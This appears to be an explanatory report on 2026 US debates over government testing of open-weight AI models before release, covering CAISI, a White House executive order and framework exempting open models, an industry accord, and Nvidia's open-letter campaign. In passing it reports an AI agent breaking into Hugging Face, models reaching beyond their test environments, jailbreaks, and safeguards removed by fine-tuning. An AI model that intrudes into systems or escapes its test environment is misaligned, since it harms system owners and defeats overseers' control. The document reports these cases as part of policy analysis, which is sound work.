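# Government Review of Open-Weight AI Models Before Release: Proposals Covering Nvidia and Other Open Developers

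## Open-weight models and government testing before release

Pre-release review is the testing of an AI model by or for a government before the public can use or download it. In the United States, it grew out of agreements between a small federal office and the companies that sell access to the most capable systems, which keep their models on their own servers. Other developers, including the chipmaker Nvidia, publish their models as files that anyone can copy, and then have little control over what happens to the copies. During 2026, officials, companies and critics in Washington argued over whether the government should test these models too, and whether it could require developers to submit them. As of early December 2026, the United States had no binding rule requiring developers to do so.

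### Weights, and who holds them

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with a very large set of stored numbers called weights, and produces probabilities for the next word or fragment. Nearly everything the model can do depends on its weights, which training adjusts repeatedly to improve the predictions. Beam, a model that the American start-up Reflection AI published in October 2026, has 501.3 billion weights, according to Turing Post. At two bytes each, a common way of storing them, they take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model takes much more expensive equipment, but anyone with the file and the equipment needs nothing more from Reflection AI.

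The weights of a closed model, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, stay with the developer, and users send the model requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone may download, run and modify the weights. A company can train the model further on private data and run it on machines it controls. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) explains that this gives the company more choice over hosting and cost than most closed models allow.

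Strictly, an "open-source" model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights. Nvidia moved in that direction with its Nemotron 3 models, releasing training data and tools so that users could test the models for security, according to The Korea Herald's *Nvidia unveils open-source AI models*. Reflection AI planned to publish its weights but keep its datasets and training process private, Particle News reported. Journalists often call both kinds open-source. The difference is minor for a government worried about misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model. Developers can also choose something in between, such as giving weights only to vetted researchers, and CFG's think-tank report *Beyond the binary* rejects the idea that they must choose between fully open and fully closed.

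People usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as training a finished model further on additional data, either for a particular task or to make it more useful in general. Fine-tuning can add abilities and remove safeguards. The result is a derivative, a model made by altering another model's weights. Distillation is a separate technique in which a new model learns by imitating a stronger model's outputs. It doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights, so people can also use it with closed models.

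### What the developer can still do after release

A company that runs a closed model keeps a good deal of control after launch. It can patch the model or the filters around it, and every user gets the change with the next request. Requests pass through its servers, so it can monitor them and cut off a customer who seems to be planning a crime. It can also withdraw the model. The public lost access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to them, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts.

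The developer of an open-weight model has hardly any of this control. It can publish a corrected version, but people who have the old one may keep using it. It cannot see users' requests, because the model runs on other people's machines. It can take down its download page, but existing copies remain. A licence may set conditions, though some set very few. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT License, which allows unrestricted commercial use and requires no registration, as SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* notes.

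SAN's account also describes a case where this lack of control helped the defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. The company tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It then used GLM-5.2, which it could run itself, and contained the intrusion. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, had no means of blocking its use by Hugging Face and would have had none of blocking its use by an attacker.

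Safeguards built into a model's weights have so far offered only limited protection. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes numerous open-weight models that users have fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. The evidence it cites suggests that filtering dangerous topics out of the training data is more robust, since users can't unlock knowledge the model never learned. Overall, though, the update describes techniques for making open models safer as immature.

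The period before release therefore matters far more for an open model than for a closed one. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, reached this conclusion in 2024. NTIA's *Recommendations* warns that once an ability appears in an open-weight model, it may be impossible to remove it completely from circulation, so restrictions can be most effective only before release. The agency did not recommend restrictions at the time because it found too little evidence of added risk to justify them, but it also lacked the evidence to rule them out permanently.

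By NTIA's reasoning, review matters most for the first open model with a particular dangerous ability, because holding back a second model with the same ability achieves little. NTIA also proposed tracking what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a new ability appearing in the leading closed models and appearing in open ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* put this lag at less than a year and shrinking; *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at only several months. Tests of closed models therefore give officials some warning of what open models will soon be able to do, but limited time to act.

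### Who does the testing

The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its mandate as reaching voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security. The center concentrates on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks.

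Anthropic and OpenAI first made agreements with the office in 2024 and later renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department did not name Nvidia, Meta or Reflection AI as partners then. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, since testers learn little about whether a model can help with a cyberattack if it refuses. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements support work in classified settings.

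The UK AI Security Institute does similar work, also by agreement with developers. When it was called the AI Safety Institute, it and its American counterpart jointly tested models before release, according to a NIST list of CAISI's work.

CAISI has also examined open-weight models, but the prominent examples are Chinese models whose weights were already public. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and assessed GLM-5.2 after Z.ai released it on 16 June. CAISI needs no agreement with the developer for such tests because it can download the weights. The results can inform buyers and officials, but they come too late to affect the release.

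A useful test of an open model before release would also have to assess what the model could do after a hostile user had trained it further. The usual test, on a version without safeguards, shows only what the model can do as it stands. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that worst-case assessment of open weights requires analysis under malicious fine-tuning, and adds that this practice is uncommon. How to estimate the worst case rigorously remains unclear.

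CAISI is a small body to carry any of this. The Associated Press, in a report that appeared as Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), gave its budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It had no permanent head in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed. It had not fallen silent altogether: on 24 November it asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and "uplift" is the extra ability that a model gives its user.)

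CAISI's independence is in some doubt too. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the White House planned to move three senior CAISI officials into its own offices. Some critics told the Associated Press that politics might influence the agency's findings. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, which it would surely need if every developer of a capable open model had to submit it for testing.

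### Four levels of obligation

"Government testing" can mean arrangements of very different force. Four levels cover most of the proposals.

| Level | What the developer must do | What the government can do about the release |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nothing by law; it may submit the model by agreement | Ask for changes or a delay |
| Compulsory notification | Tell the government about the model, and in some versions hand over its own test results | Prepare for the release or try to persuade the developer; it gains no right to run its own tests |
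| Compulsory testing | Give a government or independent tester access before release | Learn the results; it gains no veto from the testing duty alone |
| Licensing | Obtain permission before release | Refuse, or attach conditions |

CAISI's agreements are voluntary, as is the White House framework of August 2026. The framework was still unpublished a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it was to exempt open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). Nvidia has accepted a different voluntary commitment by signing an accord with the administration. The signatories have promised that by 31 December 2026 each will have its own staff and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with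 signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Unlike government testers, these auditors are private and are hired and paid by the developers.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the American system is voluntary in name only. The executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, which it said the government had requested, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The think tank infers that Anthropic's treatment frightened OpenAI into agreeing. That is plausible, but OpenAI's statement does not establish it. A request that a company could in principle decline is also legally different from a required permit.

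The same pressure would work less well on open weights. Export controls ended public access to Anthropic's models after launch because Anthropic still ran the service. An order to the developer of an open model would not recover copies that people had already downloaded, so the government would have to act before publication. For the same reason, the step from compulsory testing to licensing is much bigger for open models. A closed model can still be withdrawn after launch if it tests badly, but officials who could test an open model without being able to delay its release could not stop the developer from publishing it, even if the results were bad.

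In 2024, NTIA left open the option of requiring licences for certain classes of model or banning the sharing of their weights, but said such restrictions would heavily burden open development and should require significant evidence of risk. It was more willing to support testing, and wanted the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights became widely available.

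### The open developers, and Nvidia's reasons

Few large American companies publish capable models with open weights, and Nvidia is now the most prominent. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reported, citing a financial filing, that the company planned to spend $26 billion on open models over five years. The next generation of Nemotron, its main family of language models, starts with Nemotron 4 Super, which Nvidia announced in December 2026 for release in 2027. Nvidia is developing the model with a coalition of other firms that includes France's Mistral and the search company Perplexity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that Nvidia also expects to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The purchase would give Nvidia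 ownership of a major site for distributing open weights.

Meta led American open development with its Llama models, but by March 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had signalled that future models might not be fully open. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, a newcomer founded by former DeepMind researchers. Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, also publishes weights. OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025, its first in years (Goldman, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, 2025).

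The strongest competition comes from China. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax release nearly all their weights free of charge. FutureSearch's *Will a Reflection AI open-weight model rank as the #1 open-weights model* ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models. SAN reported that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have confirmed using Chinese open models in their products, at prices 60 to 90 per cent below the American alternatives. A testing requirement for American developers would not stop Chinese companies from publishing their weights. NTIA has written more generally that restrictions on weights depend in significant part on agreement between countries.

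In a statement carried by The Indian Express' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models*, Nvidia vice president Kari Briski said that every company and country needs accessible open models, for safety and security as well as innovation. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models, because it sells the chips that models run on. If thousands of firms run their own models instead of relying on a few closed developers, many more firms need chips and Nvidia depends less on a few very large customers. A Reuters report, published as The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, described this wider demand as a business opportunity for Nvidia. Nvidia also optimises Nemotron for its own hardware, which gives customers who build on the model a reason to keep buying its chips. That incentive matters more to Nvidia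 as Chinese developers try to train on Huawei chips.

Nvidia gains from wide and early publication whether or not a given model is safe to publish, and it is harmed by a delay for testing even when the test finds no problem. This interest does not make its arguments wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose executives have voiced scepticism about open weights, have the opposite interest because they earn their money by selling access to models that nobody else can download.

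## The White House testing framework of 2026 and its exemption for open models

A closed model, Anthropic's Mythos, drew the White House into the debate over government review of AI models before release. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but at first refused to release it to the public because it could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). The Trump administration had until then left AI developers largely alone, but by early May it was considering an executive order on vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block their release.

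Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) compared the earlier draft with the order Trump signed on 2 June and found only one substantive difference, which was that the signed order cut the government's early access to a model from 90 days to a maximum of 30.

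### What the June order provides

Much of Executive Order 14409 is about defending government networks. Section 3 covers the review process (full text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Three departments had 60 days to set it up: the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA).

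The three departments had to create a classified benchmarking process to measure models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. CAISI, which had done most of the government's earlier testing, has no role of its own in that decision. Section 3 lists Commerce, CAISI's parent department, only as one of the offices the three departments had to consult.

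The departments also had to design a voluntary framework together with AI developers. Under it a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- help the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

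The order counts the 30 days back from the developer's planned release to the other trusted partners, although news reports usually count them back from the public release. The release to partners may come some time before the public launch, so a developer that goes through every stage could wait longer than 30 days to publish. The order also sets no deadline for the government to reply to a developer, and officials need to share their assessments only "as appropriate", as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out.

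The partner stage suits closed models better than open ones. The developer of a closed model can give a hospital or a bank an account and later cancel it. The developer of an open model would have to either host the model during this stage or give partners weights that they could leak.

Section 3 ends with the clause disclaiming compulsory licensing, which the Center for American Progress later quoted against the administration. The clause covers "publication" as well as release and distribution, so it extends to posting weights online. But it limits only what officials can do under Section 3, not their powers under other laws. A developer could not enforce the clause in court, because the order's closing provisions state that the order creates no rights against the government.

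Section 3 does not distinguish open models from closed ones. The exemption for open models came later, in the framework that officials wrote under the order, so officials can remove it without a new signature from the president.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the administration's aims as strengthening cybersecurity, protecting critical infrastructure and keeping the United States ahead in AI. These aims explain why the tests cover only cyber capabilities. A model that was weak at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might never reach the threshold, although CAISI's mandate includes biological risks.

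The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says a dangerous model could also escape review if developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the problem. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would attract attackers. That risk is smaller for an open developer, which is about to publish its weights anyway, than for Anthropic or OpenAI, which could lose its most valuable secret.

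### The meeting of 4 August

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official told CNN that the framework was complete (Hadas Gold, 2026, *White House to meet with top AI companies*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were due to attend a meeting about it the next day. Some of these companies had worked closely with the White House on the text, but the day before the meeting it was still unclear how officials would define a frontier model, whether open-weight models would count, and who would run the reviews. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had been leading the work alongside Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

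Most of what is publicly known about the framework's contents comes from people who were briefed on that meeting and spoke to Axios. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. It is also unclear how this description fits with the NSA's classified threshold, since the order mentions only cyber capabilities and a score.

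According to Axios' sources, the government would store the models in high-security environments, restrict which employees could use them during the 30 days, and keep detailed logs of access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. They encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. Officials learn more about what users will get by testing a nearly finished model, but the developer then has little time to fix any problems they find.

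Many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the process. It did not yet apply to Nvidia's open models either, but the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, lists Nvidia among the companies that knew the details, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Google.

### Why open models were left out

Besides excluding open models, the framework includes a statement that nothing in it restricts them after release, according to Axios' sources. This reassures businesses that already run such models but gives much less assurance to developers that have yet to release one.

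At the same meeting, officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, Mitchell (2026) reported the next day in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

Since the White House kept the framework private, its motives for the exemption have to be inferred from other statements. In July Cairncross told reporters that the president's vision depended on securing and strengthening the country's open-source ecosystem, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open source AI models*. In August Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported a similar ambition for adoption abroad. Tech Brew read the exemption as a possible sign that the administration wanted more American open models after the recent alarm over Chinese ones. If the aim was to win users from DeepSeek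 and Moonshot AI, delaying every American release by a month would have worked against it.

In the same week as Cairncross's remarks, however, a senior White House official left open the possibility of further executive action on open-source models to address concerns about China. The August framework was unlikely to address those concerns because it is voluntary, and Chinese laboratories have little reason to cooperate with the American government. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), referring to two advanced Chinese models.

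Another, simpler explanation for the exemption is that the framework was for the most capable systems, and open models were still behind the best closed ones. In August 2026, the government gave up little by exempting models that would not have qualified anyway. The exemption would start to matter when an American open model caught up.

### The reported plan to include them

On 12 August WIRED reported that the White House planned to bring open models into the framework, apparently ending their exemption, once they reached the level of the strongest closed systems. WIRED cited people familiar with the discussions and a White House representative. The representative said that open models should enter the framework at the same "frontier level", a term that then described systems in the class of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Russian technology site iXBT described the report in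 detail in *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* ("The White House is preparing checks of open AI models before release", 2026).

The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, also relayed the report and linked the change to a shrinking gap between open and closed models. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open models trailed the closed frontier in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. Much would depend on whether "frontier level" meant the Mythos of mid-2026, which open models could soon match, or the strongest closed model at the time, which they might never match.

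WIRED's account fits what officials had told companies eight days earlier, except that the change was "under consideration" then and had since become a plan. The process would remain voluntary, so Nvidia or Reflection AI could still legally publish a model without submitting it. WIRED expected the revision within months, but according to iXBT, the White House had published no revised text, thresholds or list of models by 16 August.

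No public record shows that the White House extended the framework to open models between September and early December 2026. CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covered among the questions that outsiders could not answer. Officials wrote the framework in private and could have revised it the same way, so the lack of an announcement does not prove that open models remain exempt. Outsiders can say only that the government excluded these models in August and reportedly intended to include them later.

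### Is it licensing in practice?

If the framework is extended to open models, its effect on their developers will depend on how voluntary it is in practice. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration already in effect licenses the leading models, because it decides what standards they must meet, who receives them early and when the public gets them. Its evidence comes mainly from two cases in the summer of 2026.

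#### Anthropic's suspended models

In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited national security concerns over a reported jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic took both models offline for all users for more than two weeks and then restored access gradually, according to ChinaTechNews.com. It presumably cut off American users too because it could not reliably distinguish them from foreign ones.

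The exact legal authority for the directive is hard to establish. The Center for American Progress describes it as export controls, and Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls it a "rare Commerce Department directive". Neither cites a particular regulation, nor does the Congressional Research Service. The June order cannot have been the basis, because it doesn't give anyone the power to suspend a model. The Center for American Progress complains that Trump took control of releases without explicit statutory authority. That complaint applies more strongly to the system as a whole than to this directive, since Congress has long given the Commerce Department power over exports.

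An order like this, barring foreign access, would affect open weights much more harshly. Anthropic could in principle have kept serving Americans while shutting out foreigners. But weights on a public download page are available everywhere, so barring foreign access before release would in effect ban publication.

#### OpenAI's limited launch

The government's part in the launch of GPT-5.6 looked more like licensing. OpenAI restricted the model to a small group of customers at the government's request. In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said the company had sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, but that they could not share details of how the White House approved the names. Officials thus had a say over individual customers as well as the timing, which goes well beyond testing a model for dangerous abilities.

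OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that he did not want this to become the normal way of releasing models. The suspension of Anthropic's models may have made OpenAI less willing to refuse, but a source told Axios that OpenAI began working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models.

#### What the two cases prove

Both cases came before the August framework. They show that the administration could pull one model from the market and ration another without a framework, but they are weaker evidence of how the framework has worked since. The Center for American Progress does not cite a developer that submitted a model under the finished framework and was refused permission to release it.

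The companies may have seen a formal process as an improvement. The day before the August meeting, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the administration's action could be an important step towards a national framework with defined criteria and timelines. A developer that knows the deadline and the test is better off than one waiting for feedback on a list of customers. It is unclear whether the framework supplied a known deadline or test, given the undefined terms that Axios described.

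The government can also put pressure on developers outside the review. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over safeguards in models the military wanted to use. The designation bars the military and organisations working with it from using Anthropic's products, and the government had never before applied it to an American company, according to CNN's Gold. Anthropic was challenging it in court. The Center for American Progress regards the designation as part of a pattern of retaliation, although it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Gold also reported that the White House had been working directly with Anthropic on the order and on its latest models, and that people described this work as positive.

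A measure of this kind would also be effective against an open developer. Nvidia sells many other products, so the government could make trouble for the rest of its business, and fear of that could influence the company before it published a model.

The process most resembled licensing in the GPT-5.6 launch and least resembles it in the text of the June order. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form" but notes that it sets up classified NSA benchmarks and a government-managed review window, which a later administration or Congress could build on. Developers have less recourse than applicants for an ordinary licence, who can usually learn the criteria and appeal a refusal. Wilson Sonsini observes that a developer can do little to challenge a decision that its model is covered, because the record is classified and the order sets no standard for the decision.

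### The objections to a secret rule

Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune on the day of the August meeting that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only a select group of companies would know the details. One critic called the decision "baffling". CNN attributed the secrecy to the June order, but the order classifies only the benchmarking process. It neither requires nor forbids publication of the rest of the framework.

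There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. If the questions were public, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and hostile governments would learn which attacks worried American officials most. These reasons do not obviously justify withholding the definition of a covered model, the rules for choosing trusted partners or the timetable for a reply.

Smaller AI laboratories objected that the secrecy favoured their larger rivals. Nolan (2026) reported that critics feared Washington might be quietly deciding who got a head start. Companies outside the meeting could not tell whether their next model would qualify, or how to become a trusted partner with early access to other companies' models. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), allied governments and researchers were also uncertain about the framework. Conner,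 who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, listed several unanswered questions, including whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The problem would become more serious if the White House extended the framework to open models. Nvidia knows the details, but a start-up about to publish its first strong model might not, and it would have only one chance to get the decision right.

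Some politicians objected to which part of government ran the process as well as to its secrecy. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill to put such oversight under civilian control, said that AI governance belonged in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Senate Democrats wrote to the administration on 3 August. The Center for American Progress warned that officials might secretly accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject its Democratic counterpart. No one has reported such a case, but the concern is reasonable because outsiders would have no way of knowing if it happened.

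*Reed's view*, in Semafor's technology column, partly defended the administration. It accepted that secrecy does not inspire confidence, and noted that the government does not use secret methods to approve medicines or test car safety. But it argued that officials did not yet have a finished system to hide, and compared the state of AI testing to aviation in the 1920s. This may well be true. It would make the secrecy less sinister, but it would also weaken the case for relying on the review, because developers would be handing their most valuable models to testers who were still working out what to look for.

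### The September accord and the new task force

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a different arrangement that does apply to Nvidia, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed alongside representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump posted the two-page accord on his social network, whereas the framework is not public.

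The signatories agreed to four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An external auditor or evaluator then does its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Recent disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta of incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments prompted the concern about models breaking into other systems.

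The accord covers biological and chemical dangers, which the June order does not test for. It also has no exemption for open models. In the passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the commitments apply to every company "training and deploying frontier models", regardless of how it distributes them.

The commitment to monitor models during deployment is less useful for open-weight models because Nvidia cannot monitor copies that other people run. Nearly all the useful checks on an open model would have to happen before publication, and the accord does not require the auditor to finish by then.

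The accord also does not involve any government testing. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, though the companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. However, the text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

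In October Trump added a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that it would have to reconcile fiercely divided factions in the Cabinet, which helps to explain why no single office had taken charge of the reviews in August. Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force had formally adopted its charter by the middle of the month. Control over testing was also moving towards the White House. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, in an article carried by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

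Members of the task force met the accord's signatories, including Nvidia, on 3 December. The White House then issued a statement with dates for some of the commitments, which fall due as follows:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when the company will introduce technical controls that monitor its models |
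| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The wording gives the companies considerable leeway. By the end of December they need to announce only "a roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls, and the controls themselves can come later. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes that phrase from the statement. According to CNA, the companies "will aim" to hold the board meetings by the end of January, which is weaker than a promise to hold them. Nvidia could meet all these dates and still publish a new open model that no government tester has seen.

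## The industry campaign against restrictions, and the replies

On 24 July 2026, eleven days before the White House briefed companies on its framework, Nvidia and 24 other organisations published an open letter asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Jensen Huang posted it on X. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the independent software developer Simon Willison credits Microsoft with organising the letter. It is the fullest statement of the industry's case, but no public evidence shows that it persuaded officials to leave open models out of the framework.

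The campaign began as a defence of Chinese models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces it to the debut of Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model that came close to the leading American systems that month. Some officials responded by considering sanctions and bans. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) reported that, three days before the letter appeared, Huang called the Chinese models "excellent" and said American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use them. The signatories were therefore mainly worried about prohibition, and they hardly touched on the separate question of government testing of American models before release.

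### What the letter asks for and what it concedes

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) asks policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. It also asks them to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". The word "premature" allows for restrictions later, but the signatories do not say what would justify them.

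Much of the letter is about economics. A hospital or factory that can download a capable model does not have to train its own or pay frontier-model prices for every routine task. It can keep its data in-house, adapt the model to its work and avoid depending on a single supplier. The signatories expect competition to spread from model developers to chips, cloud services and applications.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer loses control of the weights once it releases them, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. NTIA started from much the same facts in 2024 and concluded that restrictions can be most effective before release. The signatories conclude only that prohibition is the wrong response, because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They do not discuss options between prohibition and free publication,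 such as a month of testing.

The signatories write that openness allows for benchmarking, red teaming (in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses) and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Supporters of pre-release review would object to the last of these, because tests before release are meant to find dangerous abilities that nobody has yet used. If the government has to wait for a demonstrated harm, it will act only after copies of an open model have spread, a problem the signatories themselves concede.

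The signatories also defend distillation as a common technique for improving and checking models, and warn policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. They accept that unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern, but want targeted legal and commercial measures instead of sweeping restrictions on distillation.

They do not say what makes such an effort unlawful, which was already in dispute. The day before, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot AI of using distillation to train Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Huang was more direct than the letter, saying that learning from AI and other sources of knowledge was "fundamental to intelligence", Quartz (2026) reported.

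### Who signed

The first 25 signatories included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral and Reflection AI, along with the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, according to James's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). Google and OpenAI, which do, joined the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August, the list on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, SpaceX and Nvidia's rivals AMD and Intel. It also included Uber and Coinbase, two of the companies that have confirmed using Chinese open models.

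Most of these organisations gain from cheap models that anyone can run. Dell sells servers, Amazon rents out computing power, and the venture funds own shares in start-ups that would otherwise pay OpenAI or Anthropic for every request. CNA reported that the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir had already argued publicly that models running in customers' own data centres would help control costs. The number of signatories is good evidence that many businesses want open models, but it is little evidence of whether the models are safe to publish, since few of the signatories are in a position to judge that.

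OpenAI and Anthropic are Nvidia's two largest customers, according to Quartz. Both had warned officials about China's open models, which put Huang at odds with them. He dismissed the conflict, saying open models expand the whole market and do not take business from closed services.

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observed that this left the company alone in defending a business model that Google and OpenAI also still depend on.

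### Amodei's answer

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. Open weights are irrelevant to this danger, because the worst model might be one that a laboratory trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army and security services.

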